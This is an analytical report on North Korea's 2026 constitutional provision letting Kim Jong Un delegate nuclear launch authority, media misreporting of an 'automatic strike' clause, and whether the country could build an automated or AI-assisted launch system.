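In September 2023, parliament amended the constitution to make the policy of building up nuclear forces permanent, as DW's *North Korea enshrines nuclear weapons in constitution* reported. The article on Kim's powers still gave him command only of the armed forces in general. In the present text, adopted on 23 March 2026, Article 89 makes Kim supreme commander, gives him command authority over the nuclear forces, and provides that he "may delegate" their use to a state nuclear command body, in the English wording of North Korea Leadership Watch's *DPRK Constitution 2026*.

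Pyongyang withheld the text for six weeks. The constitution had been missing from its official website, Naenara, since March 2024. South Korea's Ministry of Unification distributed a copy on 6 May, according to DW, though 38 North, an American website that analyses North Korea, dates the release a day earlier. Some caution was sensible at that point. ConstitutionNet's *North Korea's amended constitution redefines borders and rejects reunification* summarises an NK News report that called the document "purported".

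Naenara posted the full text of the revised constitution on Tuesday 10 November, according to *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers* (Reddy, 2026). *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) dates the posting to the Wednesday and cites a report in the Korea JoongAng Daily that the published version matches Seoul's copy. The analysts who wrote in May therefore had the right text, though they did not all translate it the same way.

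| Source | Basis | Wording on delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Cha and Han | Korean text, May 2026 | May |
| North Korea Leadership Watch | English translation | "may delegate" |
| Sputnik's Chinese service | Text published in November | May |
| Institute for the Study of War, main text | Its own English | Should |
| Institute for the Study of War, comparison of texts | Its own English | "may also delegate" |

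The Korean phrase, which Cha Du-hyeogn and Han Ki-bum (2026) quote in a brief for the Asan Institute in Seoul, says that Kim may delegate. Sputnik's Chinese service (2026) also used the ordinary Chinese word for "may" when it reported the version that Pyongyang published. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) uses "should" in its main text but "may also" in its side-by-side comparison with the old constitution. The "should" is almost certainly a mistake, because it would instruct Kim to delegate and he is free never to do so.

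Article 89 also sets no conditions for delegation, such as Kim's death, an attack or a loss of contact. The article would matter after a decapitation strike only if Kim had already signed a delegation order, perhaps years earlier or during the crisis. He could set any limits he liked in that order, including an expiry date. Whether he has signed such an order is secret.

Launch authority would pass to a body, although the early NK News report described "an official other than" Kim. A committee suits a ruler who fears a coup, because if several members must agree, no single member can threaten him with the weapons. But Lee expects the members to come from the top organs of the ruling party, the senior ranks of the military and the State Affairs Commission, which Kim chairs, so several of them might be sheltering with Kim when the missiles arrived.

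The constitution also doesn't provide a quick successor. The assembly elects the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, and its quorum is two-thirds of all deputies, so 458 of the 687 would have to meet during a war before anyone could legally hold Kim's command. The commission has vice-chairmen, but no article in the translation passes the chairman's powers to them. The translation omits Articles 102 and 103, which fall in the part about the assembly. In practice, a few senior men would choose the successor and the assembly would approve him afterwards. The ruling party may have its own succession rules, but according to 38 North's *Quick Take*, outsiders do not have its current charter.

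### How an old sentence became news

South Korea's National Intelligence Service briefed officials on the text the week Seoul released it. Bulin's article *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* draws on a Korea JoongAng Daily account of the briefing and shows how the confusion probably arose. It describes Article 89 correctly and correctly attributes the automatic-strike sentence it quotes to the nuclear law, but its headline places the automatic strike in the constitution.

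Other outlets missed the distinction. Fox News, citing The Telegraph, reported that North Korea had changed its constitution to require a nuclear strike if an enemy assassinated Kim, and quoted the automatic-strike sentence as the "updated provision". IntelliNews' *North Korea changes constitution to trigger nuclear strike* reported critics' warnings about hard-coding the doctrine into the constitution. ARY News' *North Korea amends law to launch Nukes if Leader attacked* and Militarnyi's *North Korea Enshrines Nuclear Retaliation if Kim Jong Un Assassinated* (which relied on the Daily Mail) traced the sentence to Article 3 of the nuclear law but called that article "updated". Gujarat Samachar's *North Korea mandates automatic nuclear strike if Kim Jong-un is killed* called it "revised" and said observers had likened the move to the Soviet Union.

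The published texts do not support any of this. Article 3 of the constitution defines who is a citizen. Only Articles 56 and 89 deal with nuclear weapons. Article 56 covers why the state has them, and neither article orders a launch. The sentence Fox News quoted is the state news agency's September 2022 translation with a few words changed.

There is no good reason to think Article 3 of the nuclear law also changed. The reports that call it updated quote no new wording. Cha and Han, who had the new constitution when they wrote on 13 May, still quote the article's crucial sentence as part of the September 2022 law. Parliament could have amended the law without announcing it, but if that sentence stayed the same, the amendment would hardly justify the headlines.

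The mistake also led several outlets to link the supposed change to the killing of Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026. The killing is a plausible motive for Article 89, which parliament adopted 23 days later, but it cannot explain a sentence that was already three and a half years old. Readers came away believing that Kim had responded to events in Iran by automating his arsenal, when he had actually added a power to hand launch authority to people he appoints.

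### An old plan or a new one

38 North treats Article 89 mainly as publicity. It argues that North Korea has very probably had arrangements to pass down launch authority for years, alongside similar ones for conventional forces, and is now using the constitution to tell enemies and its own people, in broad terms, that killing Kim would not prevent a counterstrike. 38 North stresses that the article gives Kim the option of passing down launch authority.

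The Institute for the Study of War sees the legal option to delegate as a step towards decentralised command, and says North Korea had never before mentioned delegation in connection with its nuclear weapons. It gives two reasons for the change. First, South Korea's plans to strike the leadership have made Kim's sole control a weakness that an enemy could exploit with one attack. Second, Kim has been spreading his weapons across more kinds of launcher, and mobile units that hide in remote areas may lose touch with headquarters. The institute thinks the legal option is probably necessary to deal with this problem but not enough, and it doubts whether Kim would use it.

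38 North holds that the 2022 law already provided for devolved authority, while the Institute for the Study of War holds that delegation was new in 2026. Judging by the published text, the Institute is right. Under the second clause the command body only assists Kim, and the third clause does not give anyone authority. Lee warned in 2022 that reading delegation into it might be excessive. 38 North may still be right about the secret plans, because a government can acknowledge an old arrangement whenever that becomes useful. Iraq's advance orders for its chemical and biological missiles existed for more than four years before Iraqi officials described them to inspectors.

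DW's list of the main changes includes Kim gaining "exclusive authority" over the use of nuclear weapons, which matches the article's second sentence but leaves out the third. The Korea Times (2026) gave a better summary in May, reporting that Kim's command included "the power to delegate that authority".

Which institution would receive the power matters to a ruler who worries about his officers. 38 North infers that the nuclear command body answers to the State Affairs Commission, which Kim chairs and which recently added the head of the prosecutors' office and the party official in charge of personnel and discipline. Cha and Han see the same concern in the constitution's passages on defence. They argue that Kim now wants to use the army almost as a private force without letting its officers back into politics. Kim's father relied on the army to hold power in the 1990s, which gave its officers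 political influence that Kim has spent years reducing.

If Kim delegates, he would give launch authority to a small group he picked himself, somewhat removed from the army's ordinary chain of command. Saddam Hussein made a similar choice when he turned to his security service. Delegation in a crisis would also fit Arceneaux's prediction of conditional control. But the law only gives Kim the option to delegate, and he might never use it in a crisis.

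### A machine or a standing order?

The published sentence contains the adverb "automatically" but mentions no automated system. The Korean word, like the English one, also covers things that people do as a matter of course, and a lease can renew automatically without any machine. Lee gives the clearest version of the dead man's switch reading. He refers to an "automated nuclear strike system", compares it to the Soviet Perimeter, and expects North Korea to try to build something like it in the long term, depending on its technology. By most accounts, though, duty officers had the last step in Perimeter, so the comparison would not settle whether a North Korean launch would need a person.

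Cha and Han also write that Kim has prepared a mechanism that could start a nuclear war automatically if an enemy tried to kill him. The mechanism they describe combines the 2022 sentence with the power to delegate, so it involves people who hold launch authority. The 2022 article in The Business Standard quotes Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, who expected organisational steps for the time being. For example, a senior party official might confirm Kim's death, which would release the weapons.

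The wording better supports Panda's view. A machine needs a condition it can measure, and the condition here is that the command system is "in danger". Perimeter's sensors could detect light, radiation and shock waves, but a person would have to judge whether a wrecked headquarters or a dead radio link meant the system was in danger. The attack may also be conventional, which would leave the sensors no nuclear explosion to detect.

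The phrase "hostile forces" supports the same reading. Officers who arrested Kim would certainly endanger his command system, but the law threatens foreign enemies. A person who made a few telephone calls could tell such officers from foreign enemies more easily than a machine could.

Kim keeps giving people a role in nuclear command, which is another reason to doubt that he has a reliable launch machine. The 2022 article that contains the word "automatically" also creates a command body, and in 2026 parliament allowed that body to be given launch authority. Kim would have less use for either provision if he had such a machine.

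| | Nuclear law, Article 3 (2022) | Constitution, Article 89 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who commands | Kim | Kim |
| Role of the command body | Assists Kim | May receive authority to use nuclear weapons |
| Condition | An attack endangers the command system | None |
| Result | A strike, automatic and immediate, under a plan made in advance | Kim may delegate |
| Who would launch | Not stated | The command body, if he has delegated |

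The law states a condition for launching without saying who would act on it, and the constitution names a body that could act but gives no condition. Read together, they would amount to ordinary pre-delegation, in which the command body launches according to Kim's plan once an attack endangers his control. Bulin reaches roughly this conclusion, writing that the new article allows the head of the nuclear command to decide on retaliation. This reading is an inference, since neither text refers to the other, but it explains more of the wording than the idea that a machine would launch.

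However, a government that had built a launch machine might describe it just this vaguely, to frighten its enemies without telling them how to disable it. It could also rely on officers first and keep a machine as backup. The law is partly a threat, and its drafters may have chosen the word "automatically" to suggest that nobody could be talked out of firing. Khrushchev used the word the same way when he told Harriman that Soviet rockets would fly automatically.

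Even with a standing order, Kim could not be sure that officers would fire after his death. On paper, the law takes away their discretion, but only the new leadership could enforce it, and those leaders might be relieved that the officers had waited. The law also does not specify who may declare that the command system is in danger. If missile commanders in the field could do so, a broken cable might lead them to start a nuclear war. Analysts quoted by Lincoln Daily News warned in 2022 that delegating to lower commanders in a crisis would raise the chance of a catastrophic miscalculation. If only the command body could make that declaration, its message would have to reach the crews through a communications network that the enemy had just bombed.

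### Drills, launchers and warheads

North Korea's exercises also indicate how its forces would fire, although nearly all the information about them comes from state media. In 2023 the country introduced what it calls the "nuclear trigger". Cha and Han describe a system for command and control over the whole process from Kim's instruction to the use of the weapon. It would help Kim get an order to his crews quickly, but it is not a dead hand, despite its name, because it would do nothing without his order.

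The exercises fit that description. Yong-sup Han reports in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (2026) that simulated tactical nuclear strikes on South Korean airbases, ports and command posts have become routine. He takes them as evidence of proficiency in command and control, wartime handling of nuclear material, and order authentication, the checks a crew makes to confirm that a launch order is genuine. In April 2024, state media reported that units firing large-calibre rockets had used the nuclear trigger in a simulated nuclear counterattack.

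A ruler afraid of a coup would want crews trained to refuse any order they cannot verify, because a rogue general would find it harder to misuse them. But the same training would stop them from firing after Kim's death unless someone else held valid codes or the crews had instructions for what to do if no orders came. A drill that tested the third clause of the 2022 law would have to begin with Kim out of contact, and neither Han nor the Asan Institute's brief describes such a drill.

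Kim has put more launchers near the border. In August 2024 state media showed him handing over 250 new short-range missile launchers to front-line units at a ceremony. In May 2026 he ordered an expansion of long-range artillery aimed at Seoul and the headquarters of American forces in South Korea, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Cole reports that a test on 12 October was partly meant to check an upgrade to a tactical ballistic missile. These weapons are close enough to the enemy to come under attack early, which gives Kim a military reason to let their crews fire without waiting for him. But they are controlled by ordinary army officers, the people he would least like to have that power.

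A launcher near the border does not show that a nuclear warhead is there too. State media can film a row of launch vehicles, but most of those vehicles can carry conventional missiles, and in a war many probably would.

The evidence on who guards the warheads is thin, and Arceneaux's judgement that a party body probably keeps them rests on sources from 2019 or earlier. Lee guesses that one department of the command body, probably staffed by military commanders, would plan operations and send release codes directly to the launch units, while another might be responsible for the safety of stored nuclear material. That would separate the people who can order a launch from those who look after the material, a little like Saddam's separation of warheads from missiles. The codes are also conjecture, since Arceneaux found no evidence that the warheads have locks that would need them.

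Any such arrangement will become harder to run as the arsenal grows, because each additional storage site or armed unit would need custodians whom Kim trusts. Han estimates the arsenal at about 60 to 100 weapons in July 2026, with enough new material each year for another 7 to 18. In May, United24 Media reported South Korean estimates of about 60. Even at seven a year, North Korea could add 35 warheads in five years.

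The 2022 law's threat of an automatic and immediate nuclear strike also depends on who holds the warheads. If they were still in storage when Kim died, no wording in the law could make their release and fitting automatic, let alone immediate. The threat is realistic only for warheads that Kim has already sent to their crews, and sending them out would mean taking most of the risk that a nervous ruler wants to avoid.

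## Does North Korea have the means to automate a launch?

North Korea could probably build a crude launch machine with decades-old technology. The machine would need instruments to detect a nuclear explosion, a way to notice that Kim had gone silent, a timer, and a signal to the missiles. A machine that fired before enemy missiles landed would need much better sensors than the country has. Either machine would need warheads already fitted to the missiles.

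### What each level would need

The table splits rule-based launch into two types, because a system that launches only after detecting an explosion needs far less than one that launches on warning of an attack.

| Level | What it would need | What North Korea appears to have |
|---|---|---|
| Relayed order | A link from Kim to the crews that survives an attack | Telephone lines and buried fibre-optic cable, with radio as a backup |
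| Released authority | The same link, a sensor that detects an attack, and a test for loss of contact | The cables, and the skill to build simple sensors |
| Rule-based launch after an explosion | All of that, plus armed missiles that can fire without a crew | Solid-fuel missiles, mostly on crewed vehicles, and warheads that are probably in separate storage |
| Rule-based launch on warning | Radars or satellites that recognise incoming missiles within minutes | Ageing ground radars, a radar aircraft and a spy satellite of doubtful quality |
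| Machine-judged launch | Sensors, links and armed missiles, plus computing power and suitable training data | Some AI in drones and other weapons, few advanced chips and hardly any relevant data |

The simplest arrangement would require almost no machinery. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) describes five ways for Kim to ensure retaliation if he could no longer give orders. In the "automatic" model, he prepares an order in advance, and his commanders receive it if he fears that an attack is about to remove him. The other four give a successor or military officers some discretion. According to the article, the 2022 law is closest to the automatic model, with people still carrying out the plan.

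This model needs only a way to detect an attack that calls for a nuclear response and a one-way order to the forces. If a sensor and a timer replaced the person who sends the order, the launch would be rule-based. The technical change would be small, but it would remove someone who might realise that the attack was not real.

38 North argues that an automatic launch system suits only massive retaliation and could not manage the limited battlefield strikes that North Korea also threatens. If Kim automated anything, long-range missiles would therefore be better candidates than the short-range ones near the border.

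### An explosion, a lost signal and a timer

A nuclear explosion above ground produces a double flash of light, radiation, a pressure wave and a tremor. A seismometer alone would be a poor trigger, since earthquakes and North Korea's own underground nuclear tests would also set it off. Requiring a light sensor to detect the double flash as well would rule out both.

Requiring the machine to lose Kim's signal as well makes an accidental launch much less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that the sensors wrongly report an explosion once a year and that Kim's link to the machine is down for six hours a year. The chance that a false report falls within those hours is 6 in 8,760, so the two would coincide about once in 1,460 years. In the earlier comparison of risks, the machine was safer than officers with advance orders if it launched falsely less than about once in 220 years.

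But that calculation assumes that the two faults are unrelated. In a war, conventional bombs could damage the sensors and cut the cables at the same time, so the real risk might be far higher.

A short timer gives Kim's staff little time to repair a cable, while a long one gives the enemy time to find and destroy the remaining missiles. The machine also would not respond to a conventional strike that killed Kim.

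### Recognising an attack before it lands

In *The abilities—and limits—of North Korean early warning*, Roehrig (2017) imagines 20 to 30 American cruise missiles flying towards North Korea at night, 100 to 150 feet above the sea and at more than 800 kilometres an hour. A watch officer on a patrol ship is the first to notice them, from the sound of their engines and a glint of moonlight, when they are 10 to 15 minutes from their targets.

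Radar would struggle to do better, because the curve of the Earth hides low objects. By the standard formula, an antenna ten metres above the sea could detect such a missile only from about 35 to 40 kilometres away, some three minutes before it arrived. A radar on an aircraft at 9,000 metres could in principle detect it from about 400 kilometres, which would give half an hour's warning.

North Korea has tried to fill this gap with an early-warning aircraft. In March 2025, 38 North identified a Russian-made Il-76 transport at Pyongyang's airport with a large radar dome on its back. *North Korea leader Kim Jong Un touts AI suicide drones, early-warning aircraft* cites the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute, as saying that such an aircraft would help where mountains limit ground radars, but that one would not be enough. A South Korean expert told Euronews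 (2025) that watching the South around the clock would take at least four aircraft. In RFA's *North Korea to have first early warning aircraft, satellite image shows* (2025), the American analyst Thomas Shugart called the project "very much baby steps".

The ground network is large but old. Arterburn's *North Korea's Strategic Situational Awareness Capabilities* (2020) cites estimates of more than 50 early-warning radars, including some modern ones from Iran. 38 North's *Developments of North Korea's Land-based Air Defense Systems* (2024) found that the country's network of Soviet-designed S-75 anti-aircraft missiles had remained intact since the 1970s.

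Satellites that detect the heat of a launch give the earliest warning of ballistic missiles. North Korea has struggled to get any satellite to work. The Republic of Agora (2025) counts ten launch attempts since 1998, which put three satellites into orbit. The latest of the three, a spy satellite launched in late 2023, might photograph an airbase as it passed over, but it could not watch constantly for launches. The Carnegie Endowment noted in 2023 that even South Korea and Japan, which are richer and get some warning data from the United States, had at times struggled to assess North Korean launches as they happened.

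Russia could help. RFA's *North Korea unveils its first airborne radar, AI-powered suicide drones* (2025) reports suspicions that Russia gave technical assistance with the radar aircraft in return for North Korean troops. But the Boston Globe's *North Korea gets a weapons bonanza from Russia* describes doubts about how much sensitive technology Moscow will share. Kim could also ask for Russian warning data, but an automated launch system that relied on it would let Moscow trigger a launch or prevent one by cutting off the data.

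A warning system would also make different mistakes from a detonation sensor. It might mistake a decoy or a stray aircraft for a missile, and even a correct detection would not reveal whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. Launching on warning could therefore mean using nuclear weapons in response to a conventional raid on an airfield. The United States relies on procedures as well as sensors to avoid such errors. Hayes (2026), in *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3*, summarises the American rules for preventing and managing mistakes in early warning and for reporting nuclear explosions.

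Kim has little need for a machine that launches on warning, because a dead hand, a system meant to act after his death, can wait for the explosions. Such a system therefore does not need most of the sensors he lacks. Better warning would still help him reach a bunker or hide his launchers.

### From the signal to an armed missile

Cables are probably the strongest part of the system. Cheon (2019), in *DPRK's NC3 System*, reports that the North Korean military relies mostly on telephones but also uses radio and couriers. Former officers who defected said that computerised command seemed to stop at corps level. Underground fibre-optic cable links the general staff to forward units, and Cheon thinks it probably also runs to missile bases, warhead stores and the sites mobile launchers deploy from. According to Arterburn, the national fibre network reportedly reaches every county, and North Korea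 can make its own cable.

Buried cable is hard to jam, but a launcher hidden in the hills away from the cable has to rely on radio or a courier. North Korea could copy Perimeter's command rockets, which broadcast a launch order as they flew overhead. It already builds ballistic missiles that could carry a transmitter, but every launcher would need a receiver that accepted the real signal and rejected fakes.

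Mobile launchers pose a more basic problem for full automation. Unlike a Soviet missile in a silo, a missile on a truck needs a crew to drive it to a firing position, raise it and prepare it. If a machine sent the launch order, the crew could still refuse. Kim could remove the crew by putting missiles in silos or in fixed positions with launchers already raised, but those would be much easier for an enemy to destroy.

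Solid-fuel missiles are easier to keep ready because nobody has to fuel them before launch. *Developing the Direction of Military Space Capabilities in South Korea* says that solid fuel, and launches from vehicles and trains, leave South Korea less time to find a missile before it fires. The missiles' reliability is less certain. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update* (2026), North Korean missiles performed poorly in Ukraine until Russian upgrades made them more accurate and less likely to fail in flight. A crew could report a faulty missile and fire another, which a simple automated system might not be able to do.

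The largest obstacle is that people would have to fetch warheads from storage and fit them to missiles. Cheon expects a special unit to do this and warns that it might have an accident or be ambushed on the way. War on the Rocks questions whether North Korean command distinguishes between peacetime and crisis. If it does not, some warheads may already be with their missiles, and an automated launch system would be much closer to practical use.

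### Military AI in 2026

No part of the crude system needs AI, but North Korea is investing in military AI. At the Ninth Party Congress in February 2026, Kim directed that AI and space technology serve national defence, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Vu (2026) reports in *North Korea's Risky Bet on Military AI*, an article for The Diplomat, that the plan covers every service, including the Strategic Force, which operates the nuclear missiles.

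The plan could eventually bring AI into nuclear operations, but the Strategic Force could use it for maintenance, targeting or guidance without letting it near a launch decision. The specific projects that North Korea has announced involve weapons that people launch:

- In March 2025 state media showed attack drones that it said used AI, and that September Kim called for faster development of the technology after watching a drone test, according to Korea Daily's *Not just nukes*.
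- In September 2026 Kim toured munitions factories and asked for AI and automation in weapons, as Reddy (2026), in *Kim Jong Un inspects weapons factories, calls for AI and automation upgrades*, reports.
- In October 2026 North Korea announced an AI-equipped torpedo, though Sokolin (2026), in *North Korea tests new high-precision AI-equipped torpedo*, notes that state media released no pictures of the test.
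- The same month it said that AI had altered the path of an intermediate-range strategic missile at low altitude, according to Aviation Week's *North Korea Claims 'AI-Enabled' Hypersonic Missile Capability* (2026).

The missile comes closest to nuclear weapons, but its AI steers it only after somebody has decided to fire. A program that can follow terrain or recognise a tank cannot necessarily detect whether Pyongyang is under nuclear attack.

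Vu, a visiting scholar at Boston College, doubts that North Korea can train advanced AI at scale. Export controls restrict its supply of chips, and in 2024 it generated only 4.2 per cent as much electricity as South Korea. Its best battlefield data would come from Russia's war in Ukraine, which is mostly a land war and has little relevance to a nuclear exchange.

The limits on chips and power matter less for a launch system than for a broad military programme, because a regime can direct scarce electricity to one site and running a trained model takes much less computing than training it. North Korea already has a home-grown chatbot, Fountain of Wisdom, which answers questions on science and technology (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *North Korea Deploys Its Own AI Chatbot*). Its technical position may also improve, though the lack of data would remain. South Korea's defence minister said in November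 that the North was catching up in science and technology (Park, 2026, *ROK military has upper hand but North Korea is closing gap*).

That lack is central to Vu's argument that AI would be riskier in nuclear command than in conventional forces. A nuclear mistake would do far more damage, and people would have little time to catch it between detection and launch. The nuclear force would have to train its AI on simulations, and the AI may fail when reality differs slightly from them. It might mistake a brief loss of communications for a decapitation strike, or a harmless object in the sky for a missile. Vu accepts that AI able to retaliate after losing contact could help deter an attack on Kim, but recommends keeping people involved in every launch decision.

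The argument about training data is convincing. The example of lost communications applies equally to a fixed rule. Vu also warns that enemies would target the data centres behind the AI, and that North Korea has too little electricity to spread them out. That is a problem for a system that depends on large data centres, but a small model could run on computers in a bunker.

Vu writes that North Korea has already pre-delegated launch authority to field commanders, and that AI would therefore extend an existing practice. The published law and constitution do not go that far, so an AI system that could launch would be a much sharper change than Vu suggests.

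### What outsiders could see

A move from standing orders to a machine might leave traces, but each could have another explanation.

| Sign | Why a launch machine might need it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of a rocket that broadcasts orders in flight | To reach missiles after bombing has cut the cables | A backup for Kim's own orders |
| New seismic, light or radiation sensors linked to command posts | To confirm a nuclear explosion | Earthquake research, or monitoring of other countries' tests |
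| Drills that begin with Kim out of contact | To practise the response to a lost signal | Training for officers who hold advance orders |
| Warheads kept on missiles in peacetime | A machine cannot fetch and fit them | Readiness for a quick order from Kim |

Outside reports suggest that North Korea is working toward better warning and faster strikes, with people still in charge. North Korea's radar aircraft is meant to detect planes and missiles and cannot confirm a nuclear explosion. Daily NK, a Seoul-based news site, cites an anonymous military source as saying that Kim had ordered a real-time link between spy-satellite data and the command system. If the report is true, the link would help commanders issue orders.

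North Korea's drills have also changed. *North Korea's attack drill, Wonsan Kalma slowdown and Google's blurry maps* (Hill and Zwirko, 2026) describes a September exercise that sent ballistic missiles, large rockets, cruise missiles and attack drones against a single target. Combining so many weapons takes planning and coordination, whereas a dead hand is meant to work without them.

Official claims of automation are also weak evidence that North Korea has the means to automate a launch. According to Cheon, when North Korea created its Strategic Forces Command in 2014, it said it had automated its missile launch systems. The stated purpose was to carry out Kim's directions promptly, which describes a faster way to relay his orders.

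Satellite images are better at showing large equipment than small changes. *North Korea appears to have tested ICBM engine* (Zwirko, 2026) used them to identify a possible engine test in November 2026. Such images could not show whether a closed missile canister held a warhead, or whether a cable from a seismic station ran to a laboratory or a launch computer. The crude machine that North Korea could most easily build would therefore be the hardest to spot.

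Kim might want outsiders to see evidence of an automated launch system, and he could fake that evidence. Hill and Zwirko (2026), in *Kim Jong Un's naval expansion and North Korea's misleading missile claims*, discuss manipulated state-media photographs of a supposed cruise missile test. A command-rocket test would be harder to fake than a photograph, since foreign radars could track the rocket and receivers might pick up its broadcast. Even a successful test would not show whether a person or a timer would launch the rocket in a war.
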